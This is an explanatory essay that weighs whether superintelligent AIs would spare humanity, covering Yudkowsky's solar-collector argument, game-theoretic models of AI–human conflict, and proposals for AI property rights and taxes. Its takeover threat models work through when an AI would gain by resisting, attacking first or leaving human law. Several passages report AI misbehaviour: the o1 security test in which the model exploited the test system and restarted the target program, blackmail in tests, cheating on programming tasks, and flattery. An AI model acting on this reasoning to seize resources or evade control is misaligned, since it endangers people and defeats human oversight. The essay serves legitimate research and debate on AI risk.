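Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published in 2024 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, responds to the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Such AIs might surround the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light, and Earth would then freeze unless they left a gap. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AIs would have to give up that fraction of their energy to leave the gap. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

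Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77, but he would need a reason to want to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random $77 gifts, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77.

To leave the gap in the collectors, the AIs would have to give up a share about 50,000 times smaller than the 0.0024 percent tax. If they refused even that, they would not volunteer to pay the tax. But taxes, unlike gifts, can be enforced. Arnault pays far more than $77 in tax because governments can make him. So Yudkowsky's comparison is a good argument against relying on the tax's low cost alone, but it leaves open whether anyone could force the AIs to pay.

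People might offer to buy the sunlight instead. Optimists often cite comparative advantage here, and Yudkowsky works through an example. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

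Both countries gain from trade, but the calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could seize the land without losing anything and save two hours by using it, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky doubts that people could use Earth's sunlight to make anything that AIs could not make better with the same light.

### Whether AIs would want all the sunlight

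An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no use for the whole Sun. Yudkowsky expects companies to replace such easygoing AIs with tenacious ones, because those solve harder problems and earn more money. He points to a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found a different weakness in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret.

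Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort. He also argues that if an AI had a hundred desires, at least one would probably be open-ended, so a little more energy would always help satisfy it.

But an AI could work hard at a task without wanting unlimited resources. In a February 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Joe Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over unlimited periods, but he expects companies to want AIs that plan several years ahead, for example to manage a business or a retirement fund. If output doubled every year, a few years might be long enough for an AI to seize resources and profit from them. A single AI with open-ended goals could also use up the sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

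Yudkowsky later clarified that the comparison with Arnault answers only one claim, that AIs with no concern for people would spare them because the solar system is large. He argues separately that AIs will lack such concern and that everyone will die. If AIs did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which is about 1/150,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

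### When resisting the tax would pay

An indifferent AI might still pay if refusing were dangerous. Let t be the share of its resources that the tax takes, p its chance of resisting successfully, c the share that the conflict uses up, and L the share it loses if it fails. The AI gains by resisting if

p · t > c + (1 − p) · L.

Suppose a failed attempt costs the AI half of everything it has, so L is 50 percent. The table compares three imaginary AIs.

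| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Nearly unbeatable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Cost of conflict (c) | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Expected cost of resisting | 50% | 0.6% | 0.00015% |
| Expected gain if the tax is 1% | 0.1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| Expected gain if the tax is 0.0024% | 0.00024% | 0.0024% | 0.0024% |
| Better choice at 1% | Pay | Resist | Resist |
| Better choice at 0.0024% | Pay | Pay | Resist |

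Lowering the tax changes only the strong AI's decision, because the weak AI would pay either tax and the nearly unbeatable one would pay neither. Even if conflict cost nothing, an AI would gain by resisting the 1 percent tax only if its chance of success were above 98 percent. For the smaller tax, the chance would have to be above 99.995 percent. So a very small tax could prevent conflict for a while as AIs grew stronger.

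An AI that planned ahead would consider more than one year's tax. Twenty years of a 1 percent tax would cost it 9.5 percent of its capital, so it would gain by resisting if its chance of success were above about 84 percent. The tax would need to stay low for many years to give much protection.

A very powerful AI might face almost no risk. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from people with less than a trillionth of its resources. Its chance of serious trouble would then be less than one in a billion. With those figures in the formula, an AI would gain by resisting any tax above about one part in two billion, which is almost exactly the share of sunlight it would give up by leaving Yudkowsky's gap in the collectors. Christiano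 is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but not because he thinks people could threaten such an AI.

Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI's fear of failure stops mattering once it can take over easily. But an AI might also dislike what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing, or be satisfied with what it gets by cooperating. His framework includes both factors, which the formula omits. He compares the AI to an employee who would have a 50 percent chance of success if she tried to steal $10 million from her company. Even if the odds were good, she might refuse because she thinks theft is wrong or likes her job. But an AI with many ways to take over could probably find one it did not object to.

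Researchers do not know how common it would be for an AI to take such a gamble. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) analyses how an AI with randomly chosen goals would choose between more and less power. It leaves for future research the most relevant case, in which the AI has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed.

### Why people might attack first

War is usually worse for both sides than a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from the study of international conflict. If one side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, it can expect to end up with 40 percent, so it should accept any deal that gives it more. AIs that pay a 1 percent tax keep 99 percent, so in this model they would fight only if they were almost certain to win and expected the war to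 destroy very little.

Deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war, or when one side is growing stronger. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between people and AIs. Nobody has fought such a war, and tests of AI ability are a poor guide to who would win. And if AIs were getting stronger every year, people could not trust them to keep paying a tax agreed when the AIs were weaker.

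People might then attack while they still could, and AIs that expected this might strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simple game. As long as the AI would lose by fighting, people can trust it and both sides do well. Once it would gain by fighting, people do better to shut it down first, and peace is no longer stable. A low tax helps keep an AI from reaching that point, but Goldstein's model does not cover AIs far stronger than people. He compares such AIs to someone stepping on an anthill, because they would lose almost nothing in the conflict.

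### Land, energy and human rivals

AIs might want to get rid of people for reasons unrelated to tax. If they also wanted land and energy worth 1 percent of their resources, cutting the tax from 1 percent to 0.0024 percent would only halve what they could gain from a conflict, and abolishing it would make almost no further difference. The strong AI in the table would then resist at either rate.

Soares gives two such reasons. One is that living things contain energy. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day. If so, burning the whole biosphere would give the AIs only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and they could do it only once.

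His other, more serious reason is that people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all. Carl Shulman replies that several AI guards for every person would not cost much more than keeping the person alive, and would be a tiny expense for a rich AI society. Shulman's reply seems right about an AI that already controls the world, but one still fighting for control could not spare the guards so easily.

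Industry could also make Earth uninhabitable. Christiano considers this a more important danger than AIs using up the Sun's light, and guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would slow the AIs by about a month. That is more than twice the 13-day delay that a fixed pension from year 10 would cause. In an economy that doubles every year, a month's delay lowers output on any given date by about 5.6 percent.

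A single AI in control of everything might lose very little from such a delay. But if several AIs were at war, one that paused for a month to protect people might lose the war. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for people to die after an AI takeover.

### Whether the strong always take what they can

The powerful do not always steal from the weak. Some countries have almost no army, and their stronger neighbours still trade with them instead of invading.

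Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an indifferent AI might have selfish reasons for restraint. Suppose it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will limit what it takes so that they stay. If they can do neither, a patient AI will still take only part of what they produce, because taking everything would leave it with less in later years. Thompson concludes that people would fare worst only if they could neither punish the AI nor escape it, and it cared little about the future.

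Most of these protections depend on people producing something the AI wants, but in an AI economy people might produce almost nothing of value to it. An AI that lived off human output would lose income if people moved away, whereas one that paid them pensions would save money.

Being useful to AIs would not guarantee people good treatment either. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chickens. Farmers want eggs and meat, so they keep hens in terrible conditions and have bred some chickens with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. Chickens get better treatment only when someone with power cares about them.

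Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates what share of an AI's output people would need to be able to destroy to get a good deal from it, if it neither needs them nor cares about them. That share must be larger than the share of all resources they need to live as well as they did before AI. If technology let people produce 1,000 times as much from the same resources, they would need only 0.1 percent of them, and the threat of destroying a little more than 0.1 percent of the AI's output could be enough.

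As the economy grows, people's needs become a smaller fraction of the total, but so does any fixed amount of damage they can do. If the productivity of resources and the AI's output both doubled every year, people's bargaining position would stay the same. It would get worse if AIs also became better at defending themselves, which seems likely. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This is plausible for an AI that is far away, but less so for one that wants the land people use.

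### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano's main reply to Soares is that even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh what an AI would gain by killing everyone. He estimates that doing so would increase the AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of the world's output is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that many of their members don't believe in.

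Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a similar estimate. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could ever reach. The notes give about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to do this, either because they cared about people or because others who cared would pay them. The notes also give about a 20 percent chance that a slight motivation would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that AIs would have the motivation and it would keep people alive.

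An AI might refuse a month's delay because it is impatient. It loses only a billionth of everything if it cares about the very distant future as much as about next year, but if it wants as much as possible by a certain date, the loss is 5.6 percent. Competition between AIs could also make the loss from a delay too large, or an AI might never get around to something that is a low priority.

Redwood Research still expects that about half of all people would die if AIs took over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction, partly because the takeover itself could kill many. These odds are rough guesses. One reader of the notes puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at only 10 to 15 percent.

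In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a little concern would help, because an AI would have to care in just the right way. If it granted every wish, one person could destroy humanity by wishing for it. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, as a conservationist might remove malaria mosquitoes from nature.

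Many of these outcomes would be terrible, but some would still leave people with enough to eat. An AI that kept paying an ordinary pension would not need to understand human happiness perfectly, because people could decide for themselves how to spend the money. But it would have to want people to remain free to make those decisions, which is the harder requirement.

Mohseni reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Christiano by describing concern differently. In the model, an AI gives human welfare a weight w and its own goal a weight of 1 − w. If the AI needs nothing from people and can dictate the terms, the model's formulas imply that people live at least as well as before AI only if

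w ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 2.7 · k ÷ s.

Here k measures how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources, and s measures how productive resources are in human hands. If k equals s, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 73 percent. If k is 100 times s, the weight must be at least 99.6 percent. (The exact percentages depend on the units in which one measures human welfare and the AI's goal.)

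The two arguments differ on what happens as an AI becomes more capable. Christiano imagines an AI that is willing to set aside a tiny fraction of whatever it has, so its gifts grow as it gets richer. Mohseni imagines one that weighs people's use of each acre against what it could make there instead. As that AI gets better at using land, each acre becomes worth more to it, and a fixed amount of concern for people eventually isn't enough to protect their land. Nobody yet knows which description would fit a real AI better. Many human preferences are closer to Christiano's description, since people often reserve part of their income for causes they care about only slightly.

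### Whether trained values would last

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that companies can usually train AIs to care about people if they try. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through genes, whereas training directly adjusts all the connections in an AI's network. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong. The child will very probably grow up to agree. They also point out that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because the company kept finding and fixing problems.

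Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent good. They argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what an AI would do with far more power and many more options. They cite cases of AIs blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks or flattering users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are rare and recognisably human faults, not signs of alien goals.

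However, human faults in AIs would not be very reassuring, since people evade taxes and people took the samurai's stipends. Barnett and colleagues make a better argument when they compare AIs to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. AIs will probably pass through a similar stage, in which their developers can see how they use limited power and correct them. But an AI that pays its taxes while courts can punish it might behave differently once they can't, and nobody can safely test that in advance.

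Mohseni's 2026 paper notes that researchers have already observed AIs acting on goals their developers did not intend. The paper also describes how good values could disappear even if training worked well at first. Some versions of an AI might keep more resources for themselves and so spread faster than the others. Concern for people would then last only while someone reliably punished or removed the selfish versions.

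How fast this happens depends on how much the selfish versions save by not paying. Suppose that AIs which evade a tax start with 0.1 percent of all AI capital, that the rest pay in full, and that capital doubles every year before tax. With a 1 percent tax on income, the evaders would take about 1,400 years to own half of all AI capital. If the government instead took 31 percent of the capital itself each year, the rate recommended in one version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the evaders would take only about 19 years. A small tax gives evaders very little advantage, but AIs that also took people's land and energy could spread much faster.

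## Giving AIs a reason to keep paying: Dwarkesh Patel's proposal

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs might keep paying even if they cared nothing for people, as long as they did better under human law than outside it. In *Give AIs a stake in the future* (2025), he points out that people's shares will be worth something and governments will be able to tax AIs only while today's laws, contracts and property rights survive. He therefore wants AIs to have selfish reasons to keep the legal system going.

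Patel compares AIs to American workers. By his estimate, someone who earns over $100,000 gives up roughly a fifth of that income to support old people. His estimate is plausible, since payroll taxes for pensions and old people's health care come to 15.3 percent of most wages, counting the employer's half. Few workers would choose to give that money to a millionaire retiree in Illinois. They pay because the alternatives are becoming outlaws or leaving a country where their business is doing well. Patel warns that people might well leave or cheat if the tax were 99 percent, or if the law forbade them to work at all, and that AIs would too.

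At first, AIs would lose a lot by leaving the human economy and its laws. People own the chips, factories and power stations, and Patel thinks a company run by AIs would grow much faster by leasing a car factory than by building a new civilisation in the desert. Companies also need contracts that a court will enforce, since a supplier has to ship parts before the customer pays. An AI that left would lose partners, and the AIs that stayed would outgrow it.

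This limits how high the tax can be. Suppose an AI that stays within the law doubles its capital every year before tax. The AI gains by leaving the legal system if its capital would grow faster outside that system than it does inside after tax.

| Tax | Yearly growth after tax for an AI that stays |
|---|---|
| 0.0024% of income | 99.998% |
| 20% of income | 80% |
| 31% of capital | 38% |
| 99% of income | 1% |

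An AI whose capital could grow by 60 percent a year outside the law would accept the 20 percent income tax. It would leave if the government took 31 percent of its capital, the best rate for people in one version of Korinek and Lockwood's model. An AI would keep paying the tiny tax that would fund a fixed pension after 20 years of doubling, unless it would lose almost nothing by leaving.

AIs would give up less by leaving as time passed. If the stock of machines doubled every year and AIs owned all the new ones, the factories and chips people own today would be about a thousandth of the total after ten years. According to the blog of WorkOS, a software company, Patel thinks extinction is very unlikely but that people could plausibly lose control. He imagines 7 billion people living on the surplus produced by trillions of AIs. Those AIs, like Hanson's ems but unlike workers, would never expect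 to need the same support themselves.

### A game in which neither side can trust a promise

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to ask which legal rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the standard model of war to AIs. They start from present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner who finds that an AI has goals of its own will want to delete or retrain it, and the police will help the owner. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

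The game has two players, people and AIs, and treats all AIs as one. For people, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control. For AIs, it means making people permanently powerless.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. So the AIs do better by attacking no matter what people do, and the same is true of people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner.

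A law that only protected AIs from deletion might not help either. Suppose people made AIs work for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 and people kept 3,500. The AIs would obey, because fighting would bring them only 1,000. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work, because AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AIs alone. AIs would also doubt that people would keep giving up something so valuable once they no longer had to.

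### What trade adds

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If the buyer pays 3, the seller has 3 instead of goods worth 1 to them, and the buyer gains 3. Without a court, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so the seller wouldn't deal. With a court, people could trade computing time to an AI for a vaccine, and then trade again.

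Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

A tax makes peace less attractive to AIs. If the government took 20 percent of an AI's gain from each trade, the AI would need 2,084 trades to make peace worthwhile. At 99 percent, it would need 166,667 trades, which supports Patel's warning.

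The calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would mean more trades were necessary, but if trades are too infrequent, no number would be enough. An AI that gives next year 96 percent of the weight of this year needs at least 69 trades every year, because with fewer the total never reaches 5,000. A busy AI could easily manage that. The fixed prize for attacking is more worrying. It stays at 5,000 in the game, but in an economy that doubled every year, people's property might double in value too. After ten years the prize would be about 5 million, and trade with people would have to become a thousand times more valuable to keep up.

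Even when peaceful trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to believe the other won't attack. If trade were worth 6,000 in total, an AI would do better to attack whenever it thought people were more than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade were worth 5,100, a 9 percent chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that people mean to trade.

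They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with one another have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. The trial is encouraging because it involved owning assets, which people could still do after they stopped working. But in neither case could one group replace everything the other produced.

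### Whether people would have anything to sell

In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace lasts only while AIs gain from trading with people. Trade in existing resources would end once each resource belonged to whoever valued it most, so in the long run people would have to sell their labor. Salib and Goldstein hope comparative advantage will let people do this even if AIs are better at every job.

They add the condition that AIs must be short of a resource people don't need. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and never has enough chips. It could pilot robots to repair its computers, but that would use chips it could otherwise use to find primes. Paying people to do the repairs makes sense, because people don't run on chips. If the AI were short of energy instead, people would compete with it for energy just by staying alive. Its best plan would then be to take all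 the energy and "let humans starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein think a more capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But if energy use doubled every year, the heat limit would bring the shortage back in little more than a decade.

The proposal also applies only to AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but might lose a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that if an AI could easily defeat people and had nothing to gain from them, people would die whether or not it had rights.

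### Why AIs might protect owners who do no work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Barnett's company Mechanize, drops the assumption that AIs would want to hire people. He argues that people could live entirely on their shares and land, and that AIs would leave them alone for fear of damaging property rights in general. If AIs took everything people owned, each AI would wonder whether its own property would be taken next. AIs would then work and invest less, so there would be less to buy, even for the AIs that had taken the property.

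Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent.

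During a civil war, Russia's new rulers took property from people who were using it to produce things. Other rulers often robbed less productive owners, such as England's monasteries, without serious consequences. Alaskans also work and vote, and they resemble other Americans, so an attack on them would frighten everyone else more than an attack on idle humans would frighten AIs.

The fear would not have to be very strong, though. Suppose people own 1 percent of everything and AIs own the rest. Seizing the 1 percent would make the AIs about 1 percent richer, so an AI would lose on average if the seizure raised its chance of losing everything by more than 1 percentage point. If people owned 10 percent, the extra risk would have to be more than 10 points. Assadi's argument therefore becomes stronger as people's share shrinks, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, which becomes weaker as people have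 less to sell.

### Whether AIs could keep the law for themselves

AIs could avoid the danger to their own property by adopting a rule that everyone could see didn't threaten AIs. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests that AIs might respect the property of anyone who does useful work and take everyone else's. Assadi replies that newer AIs will make older ones obsolete, leaving them idle owners like people, so AIs would have a reason to oppose such a rule before that happens. Hanson makes a similar argument about ems that expect to retire. The argument fails if AIs expect to keep upgrading themselves forever. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it.

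Filan then imagines an economy in which AIs that will never become obsolete do 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40 percent. Assadi expects the weaker AIs to strike if the strong ones rob people. The strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, but the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. In an economy that doubled every year, replacing 40 percent of all computers would take about nine months. That would be a large loss compared with the 1 percent that people owned, but it deters the strong AIs only if they can neither disarm the weaker AIs nor persuade them that their own position is safe.

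AIs might also cooperate so well that they could agree to rob people and still trust one another afterwards. Assadi doubts this, because AIs can't fully read even their own networks and so can't prove what they will do later. They could build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet doesn't rob him. The comparison leaves out the police, who are stronger than Amazon and would protect the seller.

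The simplest rule would be that only AIs can own property. Assadi says there are many ways to divide the world into two sides, and few of them lead to war. He thinks denying rights to AIs would make a war between AIs and people more likely by giving AIs a common grievance. He points to Haiti, whose first ruler after its slave revolt ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

This is a good reason not to give all AIs the same grievance, but a weaker reason to think AIs would keep people in the system once they could do without them. Suppose AIs account for 99 percent of all trade and people for 1 percent, and an AI's income depends on how many trading partners it keeps. If one AI leaves the legal system by itself, it loses nearly all its income. If half of all AIs leave together, each loses about half. If they all leave and enforce contracts among themselves, each loses only 1 percent,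 so they would all gain if leaving let them escape an income tax above 1 percent. Patel's mechanism is therefore much better at stopping a few AIs from leaving than at stopping all of them.

Assadi concedes that AIs would be more likely to take everything if people were suddenly confronted by a separate and very powerful AI society. He thinks AIs will probably join the human economy gradually, and he gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance that AIs will improve their own software explosively. Part of his evidence at the start of 2026 was that the best AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to shop online. Companies now sell agents that spend money for their users, so AIs may have less time to come to depend on human institutions than he expected.

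### Whether AIs would end up owning almost everything

If AIs could own property, they might soon own nearly all of it, as Mowshowitz expects. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. In an online discussion of their paper, they compared people to South Korea, which is less rich than the United States but grew wealthy partly by trading with richer countries. They argued that total wealth could grow so much that even a small share would make people rich by today's standards.

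If output grew a thousandfold, 0.1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. If output doubles every year, people's total income keeps rising as long as their share falls by less than half each year. But AIs could still bid up the price of land and energy, and such a small share might give people little political influence.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion to Salib and Goldstein's paper, answers that governments could tax large fortunes whether people or AIs owned them. It also argues that free AIs would speed up economic growth by working harder, inventing more and choosing the most valuable jobs. Even if AIs consumed half of all resources, people would eventually have more than if AIs had remained property. People would reach that point in about 14 years if freedom raised growth from 90 to 100 percent a year, and in about 72 years if it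 raised growth from 3 to 4 percent.

The evidence comes from human workers. For example, output rose by nearly 18 percent after Russia abolished serfdom. Serfs had good reason to work slowly for a lord, but companies can train AIs to work hard without pay. The argument applies only to AIs that have goals of their own and would work less hard if they got nothing in return.

Freeing AIs would also mean that existing shareholders immediately lost the right to everything their companies' AIs earned. Under Assadi's plan, people could own AI companies, chip makers and land, but not the AIs themselves. Filan asked why anyone would build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi said that companies could train AIs to hand over their pay willingly, or that the law could give a company a share of what its AIs earned. If that share were 10 percent, the AIs would have to earn ten times their training cost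 before the company broke even, and many investors would prefer to build ordinary machines.

AIs might not get rich. If anyone could copy an AI, competition could push its wage down to the cost of running it, as Hanson expects for ems. People would then keep most of the income through the capital they own. But AIs with no savings would have less of a stake in the legal system, and so little to lose by breaking the law.

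### Changing the law from inside

An AI that disliked the tax could oppose it legally. It could ask a court to strike down a tax that applied only to AIs, pay for a campaign against the pension, or persuade voters. Patel finds it reassuring that the American government still controls Apple, a company the country's eighteenth-century founders could never have imagined. But Apple differs from an AI in that the government can imprison the people who run the company.

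Salib and Goldstein see no need to give AIs the vote. Foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts without voting. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because a country that did would lose the benefits of dealing with them. So AIs might trust a government to keep taxes moderate even if they had not elected it.

The law could also forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. Property makes such rules easier to enforce, because an AI that owns something can be fined. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much power the AI had gained, since a forbidden purchase might do no immediate harm. They would also require AIs to record how they used their computing power, which could help tax inspectors distinguish investment from consumption.

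These rules would probably work against a few AIs that broke them. They would work much less well if AIs owned most companies, because those companies would have lawful interests in energy, land and taxes and could hire people to argue for those interests. A ban on buying influence would not cover an AI that convinced people with good arguments, or one that officials consulted on every decision. Parliament could then abolish the pension without anyone breaking the law, as Japan's government abolished the samurai's stipends.

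Salib and Goldstein are confident that people could withdraw the rights if AIs did something terrifying. But AIs that lobbied patiently would not alarm people in this way, and by the time people wanted to resist, the AIs might own much of what people would need to do so.

### AIs that care about people, or own nothing

Patel thinks it is naive to rely on making every AI love humanity enough to give up all its surplus forever. If Peru wanted a deal with China, he writes, it would offer rewards for keeping the deal and penalties for breaking it, rather than try to make each Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

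But companies choose how to train AIs, while Peru has no such influence over China's leaders. A government could also still give AIs a stake in the law if they were trained to care about people. Assadi agrees that AI property rights would do little for human safety if companies could guarantee that AIs would always do what people wanted. He expects the first capable AIs to be easy to align, but he sees property rights as protection because he thinks the values of later generations will drift as some kinds of AI spread more than others.

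The opposite approach is to keep AIs as property and tax human owners and companies, as the government does now. Salib and Goldstein think this is dangerous if AIs have goals of their own, because owning nothing is like paying a 100 percent tax and leaves an AI with nothing to lose by rebelling. An AI that wanted nothing for itself would not mind, so the danger depends on how well companies can train AIs.

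| Approach | Who pays the tax | Why they pay | What limits the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs own property | AIs and human owners | Leaving the legal system would cost them more | What AIs would lose by leaving together |
| AIs care about people | AIs or human owners | AIs want people to have the money | How much AIs care, compared with their other goals |
| AIs own nothing | Human owners | Courts can force them, if AIs obey the courts | Politics, and the need for investment |

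If AIs own nothing and reliably obey, the government can choose the tax that is best for people, including the high rates in Korinek and Lockwood's model. Human owners would object, but AIs would not. If AIs own most of the capital and don't care about people, the same rates would give them a reason to leave or to change the law, so the government would have to set lower rates.

A critic of Salib and Goldstein suggests a compromise in which the first capable AIs could own property, but only up to a limit, and endless copies would not get the same right. The limit would stop AIs from owning everything, but it would also act as a 100 percent tax on any AI that reached it. Those would be the richest AIs, with the most power to resist.
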